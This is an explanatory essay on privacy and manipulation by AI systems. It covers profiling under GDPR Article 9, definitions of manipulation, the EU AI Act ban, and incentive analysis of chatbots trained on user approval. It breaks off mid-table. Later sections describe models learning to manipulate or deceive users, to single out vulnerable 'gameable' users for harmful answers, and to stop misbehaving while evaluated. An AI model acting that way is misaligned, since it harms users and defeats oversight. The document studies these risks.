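All three accounts agree about a leak to people who can tell whom the data describe. Elliott and Soifer note that anonymous information may do less damage. They compare it to a woman caught with only a small towel, who wraps it round her head so that nobody recognises her. Years of listening history may be harder to anonymise, because friends could recognise someone from their unusual taste.

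The leak also shows that people can lose privacy by accident, even on the narrowest of the accounts. Training could produce the inference without anyone specifying it, and a security fault could then expose it to strangers without anyone wanting that, although engineers might well have foreseen both.

### What users accept

People's reactions show which features of an inference matter to those it describes, though they can't settle what privacy is. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, who uploaded their chat histories to a tool that extracted facts from their messages and drew further conclusions from those facts. For example, if a user had asked ChatGPT for help with an email about sick leave, the tool might suggest that the user felt pressure to work while ill.

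The tool sorted its inferences into six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. That gave 215 inferences in total, 12 for each participant except one, who had only a single inference about relationships. Participants rated each inference from 1 to 5 on questions such as how accurate, useful, surprising and intrusive it was.

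Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort rating was 3.97 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 rated at least one inference 2 or lower. One participant, told that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." The 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising.

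Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they considered right, as well as 22 that they considered wrong. In one of the wrong ones, the tool treated a job advert pasted into a chat as a description of the participant who had pasted it. One of the accurate ones concerned legal records related to gender identity, a subject the participant considered sensitive in the current political climate.

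Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with different uses of each inference:

| Use | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company improves its conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools personalise actions they take for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

These ratings fit contextual integrity best, because comfort with the same inference depended on who would use it and why. Monteiro and colleagues built the study around that theory, but participants were still free to rate all three uses the same. However, the questions paired each recipient with only one use, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the inference or to its use in advertising.

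The participant who said "it knows" seemed to react to the system itself as something that had learned about her. Elliott and Soifer would have to call that reaction a mistake, or say it was really about who might read the inference later. Another participant was thinking about the company when she remarked, with some discomfort, on how much she had shared with OpenAI.

People can also accept an inference and still consider it a violation. One participant was comfortable because they had "consented and signed away that violation" in return for help with emails. The study could only measure reactions to inferences that participants saw, so it is poor evidence about inferences that stay hidden. The participants were few and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from those ChatGPT makes on its own.

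### Article 9 and inferred data

A company can break European privacy law without any employee looking at the data. Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing" a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions, including explicit consent. Processing includes storage and automated analysis.

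The EU Court of Justice has applied Article 9 to traits that data reveal only indirectly. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people to declare their private interests, which an ethics commission then published online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing this name counted as processing sensitive data, because it can suggest the partner's sex and so the declarant's sexual orientation.

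*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) dealt with Facebook's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, which can reveal such things as sexual orientation. The Court said that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company aims to obtain sensitive information. The same reasoning covers a profile that the company foresaw but didn't seek, or one that it overlooked.

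In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The Court treated customers' order details as health data because a probable inference about a customer's health was enough, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

On this reading, Article 9 could apply to all four earlier cases, including the unused guess and the false one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that advertising, Community Notes, recommenders and chatbots all violate Article 9. They rely on the Court's statement that the rule covers data that can reveal a trait after "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

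Their conclusion is convincing for Community Notes, where the software has to calculate each rater's viewpoint. It is less certain for recommenders. In the three judgments, the deduction took one or two steps that almost anyone could follow, such as inferring an illness from a medicine, whereas inferring politics from X's embeddings took a large statistical search. A company could argue that numbers nobody can interpret don't "reveal" anything, but a court might find that ranking accounts by those numbers already uses the political information, even if nobody translates it into words. None of the three judgments decided that point.

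People also have fewer rights over guesses than over facts they supplied. Custers and Vrabec (2024) review the GDPR's rights in *Tell me something new* and conclude that people can ask a company to erase inferred data but not to correct it, and that they have only a partial right to see it. The Article 29 Working Party's earlier guidelines were more generous, extending the right to correction to the profile itself. If Custers and Vrabec are right, Ben can have the false guess deleted if he finds out it exists, but he can't make the company replace it with the truth.

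### Proposed changes to Article 9

A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have reversed much of this case law. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy*, from the privacy organisation noyb, sets the draft beside the current law. The draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a specific person's trait. Ana's listening history reveals her religion only indirectly, so a company could have argued that it fell outside the rule.

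The Commission dropped this limit before it published its proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Anu Talus chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. She was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025) in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The published proposal contained a narrower exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the exception's aim but asked for changes. They describe it in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* as covering "incidental and residual" processing while a company develops or operates AI.

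That description fits a training set in which a few people happen to mention an illness, but it fits a political direction less well. Perhaps nobody at X sought the direction, so it could count as incidental, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's reconstruction predicted X's actual recommendations less accurately without it. Information is hard to call residual if the system relies on it.

The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, though Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Their position would allow companies to use sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards, according to White. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl reported was due in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have proposed many changes, and noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments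 to the privacy rules alone. The current Article 9 and the Court's broad reading of it still apply.

### The regulatory dilemma

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that passive profiling leaves regulators in a "double bind". Exempting it would let companies exploit profiles they never set out to build, while covering it would make a large class of recommenders and chatbots unlawful.

The danger of an exemption depends on how lawmakers write it. They could exempt a profile only until the company discovers it or has good reason to suspect it exists. A company that found a political direction and used it to target ads would then lose the exemption. But this rule would reward companies that avoid looking, so lawmakers would also need to require tests for sensitive traits.

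The other side of the dilemma is harder to resolve. X could ask Community Notes volunteers for explicit consent, because it knows the software needs their viewpoints. But the music service can't ask Ana to agree to an inference about religion if nobody there knows the software makes one. If she ticked a box allowing the company to infer anything, she would know almost nothing about what she was accepting. If nearly every personalised service breaks the law, regulators have to choose which ones to pursue, and companies can't easily predict which will be next.

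Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's remedy is to train a model so that it can't predict the political leanings of public figures. This is harder to do for health or sexual orientation, which Article 9 also covers, because it is much less clear which public accounts developers could use. A developer might therefore stop a model from predicting political leanings and still have no lawful way to test whether it can predict depression.

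Another approach is to regulate an inference after a system makes it. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject a new inference, correct or restrict it later, and approve each outside recipient. This could work for a chatbot's memory, because a person can read and dispute an entry such as "User has been feeling lonely." It wouldn't work for a position in an embedding, because the user couldn't read the numbers that represent it. Limits on who may receive those numbers would still help, since they don't depend on the user understanding them.

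### The profiling paradox

Strict rules on profiling can also catch personalisation that people want. *From Categorical to Contextual* (Nannini, 2025) calls this the "profiling paradox" in its discussion of the EU's AI Act. The Act classes AI systems in areas such as education and employment as high-risk and gives their developers extra duties, including assessments, documentation and monitoring. A developer can normally avoid these duties by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's broad definition of profiling.

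As a result, a tool that suggests university courses may face the same duties as one that rejects job applicants before a human sees them. A learning platform that stopped profiling to avoid these duties might no longer detect that a student was struggling with mathematics. Nannini also worries that the costs would favour large companies, and that developers would choose opaque systems that don't profile over transparent ones that do.

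He proposes that courts judge a system's influence by four factors: how much weight its suggestions carry, how easily people can reverse the results, how clear its explanations are, and how much choice it leaves people. The course tool would probably pass, since students can read the full catalogue and change courses. The hiring tool would fail, because a rejected applicant can't recover the missed opportunity.

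The paradox is a good reason not to treat all profiling alike, but it doesn't justify every inference that a useful system makes. To help a student, a learning platform needs their mathematics results but not their religion. The argument also has limited reach, because high-risk status adds duties rather than banning a system, and it applies only in the areas that the Act lists, which would normally exclude the music service. Article 9 is stricter and broader, so it could restrict useful personalisation more.

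Nannini's test would also miss some of the risk from passive profiling. Suppose the course tool had learned to recognise students' religion from the societies they joined and the lectures they missed. The tool might still pass as low-risk because students could ignore its suggestions. None of the four factors directly measures which sensitive traits a system has inferred or who could read them after a leak.

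## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Suppose the music service's software plays sad songs to some listeners after midnight because those songs have kept them listening before. The listeners had meant to go to bed, and in the morning they regret the lost sleep. Nobody at the company asked for this. Some philosophers would say that the software manipulated them. Others would say that it can't have, because manipulation requires an intention and neither the software nor its makers had the required one.

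### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Suppose Ben is about to cancel his music subscription. The service could persuade him to stay by listing what he would lose and leaving the decision to him. It could deceive him by falsely claiming that no other service carries his favourite band, or coerce him by threatening to publish his listening history. It could also play the song from his wedding while he looks for the cancel button. This looks like manipulation, even though it gives him no reason to stay, tells him nothing false and leaves him free to go.

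The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish manipulation from persuasion in a similar way. Persuasion works openly and helps people weigh information for themselves, while manipulation is mostly covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

Manipulation is harder to distinguish from coercion. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes a dilemma. If people go along with an influence willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, but if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Many writers respond that manipulation is hidden, so its victims act willingly only because they can't see what is influencing them. Klenk rejects this because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when the victim sees what is going on.

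Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but a manipulator can also use the truth. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. The voters form well-founded beliefs about the environment and are mistaken only about her.

### The argument that algorithms cannot manipulate

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

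1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them in a particular, faulty way.
2. Algorithms have no intentions.
3. The people who make an algorithm often don't intend it to influence users in that way.
4. So an algorithm can steer its users without anyone manipulating them.

The first premise comes from the standard definitions. The philosopher Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and relevant and that emotions should suit the situation. These are the manipulator's own ideals for the other person, just as lying means saying what the speaker believes is false. By this definition, the music service manipulates its tired listeners only if it has some view of how they ought to feel and tries to make them feel otherwise.

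Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities" (quoted by Carroll and colleagues). They also require the influence to succeed, so an attempt that the target sees through doesn't count. The sad songs meet this definition except for the intention. The listeners don't know why the songs are playing, and the service has found a weakness in how they decide when to stop.

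Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as an intention. If an intention must be a conscious mental state, few people would attribute one to a recommender. Carroll and colleagues use a looser standard that requires only planning. A chatbot agent that compares several messages and sends the one most likely to make a user give in could meet that standard. The premise is therefore easier to defend for software that only predicts listening time than for such an agent.

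Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, explains why the third premise is often true, or at least hard to refute. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own. Its statements and decisions could be evidence of them, but companies control these carefully, and what they admit is usually too general to establish intent. For example, Google advised app developers to consider several ways of making money, and other writers cited this as a sign of manipulative intent. Graff replies that the advice doesn't mention any kind of influence on users. Looking for a guilty employee may not help either, because a harm can be foreseeable to a company as a whole even when no single person in it had enough information to foresee it.

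Some intention-based accounts require less. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator only needs to intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A manager who wants longer listening sessions and doesn't care what produces them might fit that description, even without knowing about the sad songs.

Even if all three premises are true, software might still be able to find a person's weak spot and use it against them without anyone wanting that to happen. It would follow only that the word "manipulation" doesn't apply.

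### The engineer and Daniel

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises *Manipulative Machines*, a 2022 paper by Pepp and colleagues that defends a definition of manipulation that does not require intention. It tests the definition on two hypothetical cases.

In one example, an engineer at Instagram builds a recommender to show people videos and adverts that will interest them. It measures interest by how long they watch and how often they click. After training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer did not foresee this and expected the system to find things people already liked.

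On Noggle's definition, the second group of viewers hasn't been manipulated, because nobody was trying to give them faulty thoughts or feelings. Someone who thinks they were manipulated could drop the requirement of intention and define manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making.

Daniel's case shows why that is too broad. He has been sober for three months and has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

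Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. A behaviour or feature is manipulative only if its tendency to influence people in this way helps to explain why it is there. The recommender shows propaganda partly because propaganda gets people to watch more than they would rationally choose to. If viewers had closed the app instead, training would have moved the recommender towards other videos. The stranger's face, however, would have looked the same even if Daniel had felt nothing.

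Training rewards watching time whatever produces it, so the condition needs to be applied with care. Suppose the propaganda holds 100 viewers for ten minutes each, but 60 of them would have skipped it if they had stopped to think. A cooking video would hold the same 100 people for an average of six minutes. If everyone reflected first, the propaganda would average only four minutes (40 viewers at ten minutes each, spread over 100 people), less than the cooking video. The propaganda therefore wins because it bypassed the judgement of those 60 viewers. If the cooking video held people for only three minutes, the propaganda would win either way, and bypassing would explain much less of its success.

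The same test separates profiling from manipulation at the music service. If Ana gets hymns because she enjoys them and would choose them on reflection, her profile helps explain why the service chose them, but nothing has bypassed her judgement. The midnight songs do bypass people's judgement if the service selects them only because tired people don't stop to decide.

One might object that the definition is still too broad. A baby's cry probably evolved partly because it makes parents act before they think, and few people would call it manipulative. Pepp and colleagues can answer that they present their condition as necessary but not sufficient for manipulation. But they then need a further condition to determine which of the cases that meet it are manipulative.

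Both cases show that if a recommender behaved this way, the engineer's surprise would be no reason to deny that it had manipulated people. The cases are invented, so they can't show that real recommenders do behave this way. The example also covers unforeseen side effects, since the engineer had never thought of this one. In the Cardiff University summary, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and companies are responsible for taking suitable precautions before they release it.

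### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk keeps the manipulator's state of mind in the definition, but requires that a particular aim be missing from it. He argues that manipulators' choice of method isn't guided by the aim of showing the other person reasons for acting. He calls this negligent influence.

One of Klenk's examples is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat salad but isn't trying to make them choose it badly, so Noggle's definition doesn't apply, yet Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation. In another example, a husband who cooks terribly tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. He wants her to eat and doesn't care whether she has a good reason to, but he isn't trying to give her a faulty belief or an unsuitable emotion.

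This definition applies easily to a company that picks whichever recommender produces the longest sessions. The case of the hypothetical Instagram engineer is less certain, because he was trying to match people with things that already interested them, which shows at least some concern for their own reasons. If his managers later saw the gun adverts and left the system running for the revenue, they would be careless in Klenk's sense, even if he had not been.

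Klenk's definition may also cover too much. A service that plays an upbeat song to cheer people up isn't giving them reasons, but it hardly wrongs them. If this counts as manipulation, then calling something manipulation is no longer enough to show that something bad has happened.

The table compares the four definitions. Where the philosophers didn't discuss a case themselves, the entry is what their definition seems to imply.

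| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | Pepp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's recommender | No, nobody intends it | No, nobody intends it | Depends on how much care its makers took | Yes |
| The stranger Daniel sees | No | No | No, the stranger chose no method of influence | No |
| The husband's threat | No, it is open | No, according to Klenk | Yes | Probably, as he makes it because it works |
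| The cafeteria | Only if the manager hides the purpose | No, according to Klenk | Arguably | Probably, if pupils choose without thinking |

The definitions agree about Daniel but disagree about the recommender. Someone who says that algorithms cannot manipulate people therefore relies on one family of definitions. Those definitions also work poorly for the husband's threat, which involves no computer.

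### Graff's alternative

Graff thinks the standard accounts of manipulation are a poor tool for judging social media, because critics who use them have to look for an intention that they may never find. He stays neutral on whether social media's influence counts as manipulation, and is concerned instead with the risk to people's autonomy.

In his example, Alice scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. The platform's software has learned that people like her tend to click on adverts for concert tickets in the evening, after seeing such photos. It shows her one, and she buys two tickets for a band she vaguely likes. In another version, she sees no advert, but her friend Brandon happens to message her at that moment to invite her to the concert. Alice may decide just as badly, but Brandon didn't know how she felt and would have sent the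 same message anyway.

Pepp and colleagues can distinguish the two versions, and Graff accepts that their proposal moves in the right direction. But he objects that nobody can say for certain why a complex neural network selected a particular advert. If a charge of manipulation depends on that explanation, a company could escape the charge by pointing out that its system is opaque.

This is a serious difficulty for a regulator but less of a problem for the definition, because a behaviour can have an explanation that nobody has found yet. The company also knows what it rewarded in training. It could run a trial in which it stopped rewarding evening clicks and see whether the sequence of party photos and ticket adverts disappeared. It would then learn a good deal about why the sequence exists without having to interpret the network.

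Graff proposes that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it meets two conditions:

- It predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy.
- Whoever exercises the influence could refrain from it.

For Graff, autonomy means being able to act on good reasons, and acting on reasons that fit one's wider commitments and plans. Alice's purchase may meet neither condition, since envy at some photos is a weak reason to see a band she barely knows, and the trip may have little to do with anything else she wants. Graff treats the wrong as a kind of negligence, because the company knew or should have known about the risk and did nothing.

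The word "predictably" makes Graff's view narrower than the intention-free definition in one respect. If no reasonable person could have foreseen that a recommender would learn to exploit tired listeners, Pepp and colleagues could still call the result manipulation, but on Graff's view the company did nothing wrong until it had grounds for suspicion. His view is broader in another respect, because it can condemn a company for running a risk even if nobody can establish why the system behaved as it did. Graff describes features that should prompt an investigation rather than sharp criteria, and he accepts that there will be some false alarms.

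### Four things to measure

Carroll and colleagues take an engineering approach, asking what one could measure in an AI system. They find that existing definitions of manipulation draw on four properties, which they call axes. Each property, used alone, would miss some cases that look like manipulation.

| Axis | What it asks | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does influencing people raise the system's reward in training? | Manipulative behaviour that arises by chance |
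| Intent | Does the system plan its influence? | Manipulative phrases that a chatbot repeats from its training text without planning |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | An open guilt trip |
| Harm | Are people worse off as a result? | A trick that improves someone's health |

An incentive is the easiest of these to study before anyone releases a system. Researchers draw a diagram of what affects what, then look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through a change in the user. At the music service, the path would be:

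song → listener's habits → later listening → reward

Suppose a calming song keeps someone listening for 40 minutes tonight and 40 tomorrow, while a sad one keeps them for 30 minutes tonight but leaves them in a mood to listen for 60 tomorrow. A system that counts only tonight's listening picks the calming song. One that counts both nights picks the sad song, because it leads to 90 minutes of listening rather than 80. The second system has an incentive to change the listener, because doing so increases the total. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that optimising over a longer period creates more opportunities for manipulation.

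Developers could try to remove the incentive by rewarding the system only for tonight's listening. That would work in this example, but not if sad songs also kept people listening longer on the first night. Carroll and colleagues mention another method, where the system learns from a deliberately false model of the world, in which its choices don't change the user.

An incentive to manipulate people doesn't guarantee that a system will do it, because the system may have too little data or training to discover how. The training objective alone also doesn't reveal every risk, since a language model that learns to imitate internet text may pick up manipulative ways of speaking from the people who wrote it.

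Intent is meant to distinguish systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by accident. One proposed test is to change the effects of a system's actions and observe how it responds. For example, a streaming service might keep people awake by playing sad songs. If the songs stopped having that effect and the service switched to cliffhanger podcasts, it would appear to be pursuing a goal. The lost sleep makes listeners equally tired whether or not the service passes this test.

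Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed a system trying to change them, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Almost any recommender is also covert to some extent, since few users understand it. Using covertness to identify manipulation would therefore include too many systems, and it would also miss manipulation through open pressure.

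To measure harm, a researcher has to know how the person would have fared without the system. Comparing people before and after they use it isn't enough, because people change anyway and many of the changes are good. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how someone's preferences would have shifted without a recommender and to use that as the baseline, though it can't be observed directly.

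A 2023 paper did not settle on one definition of manipulation. It concluded that nobody could rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it, but it did not claim that any system had done so. Later experiments tested that stronger claim on models trained with user feedback.

### The European Union's ban

European lawmakers had to choose a definition of manipulation, at least for the worst cases. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", under certain conditions. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

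The European Commission breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
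- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

"Purposefully" suggests that somebody must have had a purpose, while "effect" suggests that the result is enough. The drafting history partly explains this apparent conflict. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it added "effect" so that the ban would also cover unintended distortions.

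The Commission resolves the tension by not requiring the purpose to be a person's. Its guidelines interpret purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A system can meet this description even if nobody intended it to manipulate anyone. It may have learned the techniques from training data that contains a lot of manipulation, for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, or because manipulating the people who rated its answers earned it better ratings. Likewise, the "objective" of distorting behaviour can be one that the system pursues implicitly.

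The definition by Pepp and colleagues explains how a technique "objectively aims" at something without anyone aiming it. The technique is there because it works on people. On this reading, the Act could cover the engineer's recommender if the harm was serious enough.

The guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot whose provider wants it to help people live healthily. Instead, it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The ban applies even if the provider didn't intend any of this, because the chatbot can distort behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider hasn't taken suitable measures to prevent it.

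### Incidental results and disclosed errors

The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", which it does not count as purposefully manipulative. The exception applies only if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

The guidelines don't include an exact test for distinguishing incidental manipulation from learned manipulation. A reasonable test would be whether training rewarded it. If a chatbot's wording of a warning once happens to frighten someone into a bad decision, the manipulation is incidental. If frightened users gave better ratings and the chatbot became steadily more alarming through training, the manipulation would be learned. The developers wanted neither outcome.

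A similar exception covers hallucinations, which are false statements that a generative model makes up. The Commission says these may fall outside the ban on deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and the system isn't meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary mentions only the need to disclose that hallucinations can occur, which makes the exception sound easier to use than it is. A medical chatbot that warns users about hallucinations might still not qualify.

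The guidelines make no such allowance for learned deception. They say that a system may learn deceptive techniques simply because these improve its performance, and give the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and stops misbehaving until the evaluation ends.

### Foreseeable harm

The ban doesn't require intent, but it doesn't hold companies responsible for everything. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which contains the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, says that a provider need not intend to cause significant harm. But it adds that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider couldn't control or reasonably foresee. The guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider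 knows nothing about.

A company could use that sentence to argue that intention still matters, because if intention were irrelevant, there would be little reason to say when it can't be assumed. The Commission's reading fits the word "effect" better, but it is not final. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU Court of Justice.

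In practice, the Commission's approach resembles a negligence rule, because it depends on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. Among the five cases described earlier, the ban could cover manipulative effects that the builder foresaw or overlooked, but probably not those that nobody could have foreseen. This approach is closer to Klenk and Graff's view than to Noggle's.

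Knowledge also matters under Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The guidelines say that a system with an accidental bias against poor people doesn't automatically exploit them. But if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them significant harm, and doesn't correct it, the provider should count as exploiting them.

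The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday influence. In one of the Commission's examples, a music platform detects listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing music. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely in this case. The hypothetical service that keeps people up with sad songs is less careful, but a few lost hours of sleep would hardly count as significant harm. Months of worsening illness in someone with depression could.

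Slowly accumulating harm may be hard to prove. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent chatbots from reinforcing a person's low mood over weeks or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act does cover accumulated harm, and the Commission's guidelines mention companion apps that make people emotionally dependent. Krook's worry is still reasonable, because a regulator would have to show that the harm came from the chatbot's technique rather than from the illness that led the person to use it. He also doubts that telling users they are talking to a machine will help much, citing evidence that such labels can increase their trust.

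No one yet knows how well the ban works. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced action under Article 5. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted in May that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that there was little practical experience so far. The Commission expected the existing bans to cover the most harmful cases of addictive design and self-help chatbots. The claim that the Act reaches unintended manipulation rests on the Act's wording and the Commission's interpretation until a regulator or court decides a case in which nobody meant to manipulate anyone.

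## How training on user approval can single out vulnerable people

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act mention systems that learn to manipulate people because manipulation earns better ratings. When a chatbot's users supply the ratings, it may also learn which of them to manipulate. Most people who ask for help with a gambling problem will probably approve of sound advice, but a few may prefer to hear that their luck is about to turn. People whose approval a chatbot can win with a harmful answer are called gameable users. To win the most approval, a chatbot would encourage these users to gamble and give everyone else sound advice. It would have to tell the two groups apart, which is a form of profiling, even if its developers only wanted satisfied users.

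### Incentives to influence users and to tell them apart

The path from song to reward at the music service was a simple causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives exact rules for finding incentives in such diagrams. One point on the diagram stands for the system's decision, another for its utility (here, the reward), and the others for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the system has that information when it decides.

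For a chatbot that learns from ratings, the diagram could contain these paths:

- gameability → cues in the conversation → answer
- answer → user's state of mind → reward
- gameability → reward

A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if influencing it is a way to get more reward. The test is to imagine that the chatbot's answer affected the user's state of mind as a different answer would have, but kept all its other effects. The incentive exists if this would change the expected reward under every optimal strategy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing being influenced, to the utility, as the second path above does.

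In one example, a recommender chooses posts that change users' opinions, which affect what they click. The recommender might get more clicks by making people emotional, if emotional people are easier to predict. The designers could remove this incentive by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions.

An instrumental control incentive explains why a chatbot might try to change how people feel, but not why it would treat some people differently from others. Explaining the difference requires what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive, which exists when every optimal strategy makes the decision depend on some fact. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school. If race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, the predictor has an incentive to respond to race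 even though it never receives race as an input. Likewise, the chatbot has an incentive to respond to users' gameability through cues in the conversation.

A diagram can show that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether it exists for a particular set of numbers. For example, a cue that is right only slightly more often than chance may not be worth acting on.

### How accurate the cues must be

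Suppose each user gives a reward of 1 for an answer they like and 0 otherwise. A share *g* of users are gameable and like only the harmful answer, while everyone else likes only the safe one. A chatbot that always answers safely gets an average reward of 1 − *g*.

A chatbot that targets gameable users detects a share *t* of them and gives them the harmful answer. It also misjudges a share *f* of the other users and gives them the harmful answer by mistake. Its average reward is *gt* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*), so compared with always answering safely:

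gain from targeting = *gt* − (1 − *g*)*f*

The table applies this to 10,000 users, of whom 2% are gameable, with a chatbot that detects 90% of those.

| Other users misjudged | Approvals gained | Approvals lost | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 98 | +0.0082 |
| 3% | 180 | 294 | −0.0114 |

Targeting stops raising average approval once the chatbot misjudges about 1.8% of ordinary users. In general, targeting raises approval only if *t*/*f* is greater than (1 − *g*)/*g*, which is 49 in this example. The ratio *t*/*f* is the likelihood ratio of the cues, which was 2 for each sign of churchgoing in the music service example. Six independent cues of that strength would be needed to pass the threshold. If half the users were gameable, the threshold would be 1, so any cue better than chance would be enough.

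Targeting a small group is therefore unlikely to increase a model's overall approval unless the group's members are easy to tell apart from other users. A habit of chatting late at night would be far too weak a cue. A memory entry describing someone as easily led might be strong enough, as might weeks of messages about a crisis.

The threshold also depends on how much ordinary users dislike the harmful answer. If each mistake reduced approval by only 0.2 instead of 1, targeting would produce a net gain even with 3% of them misjudged, because the 294 mistakes would lose about 59 approvals. Developers can make targeting less rewarding by penalising harmful answers. With 1% misjudged, a penalty of 0.3 per harmful answer would reduce the gain from 180 to 126 and raise the loss from 98 to about 127, so targeting would no longer produce a net gain.

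Even when targeting vulnerable people increases approval, a chatbot may not learn to do it. Training can reinforce only the answers a model produces, and a model with good safety training may almost never encourage anyone to gamble. A gain of 0.0082 is also less than one extra approval per 100 conversations, which could be too small to distinguish from noise in real ratings.

### The experiment with simulated users

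In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model could learn this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the updated model.

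They used four settings:

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
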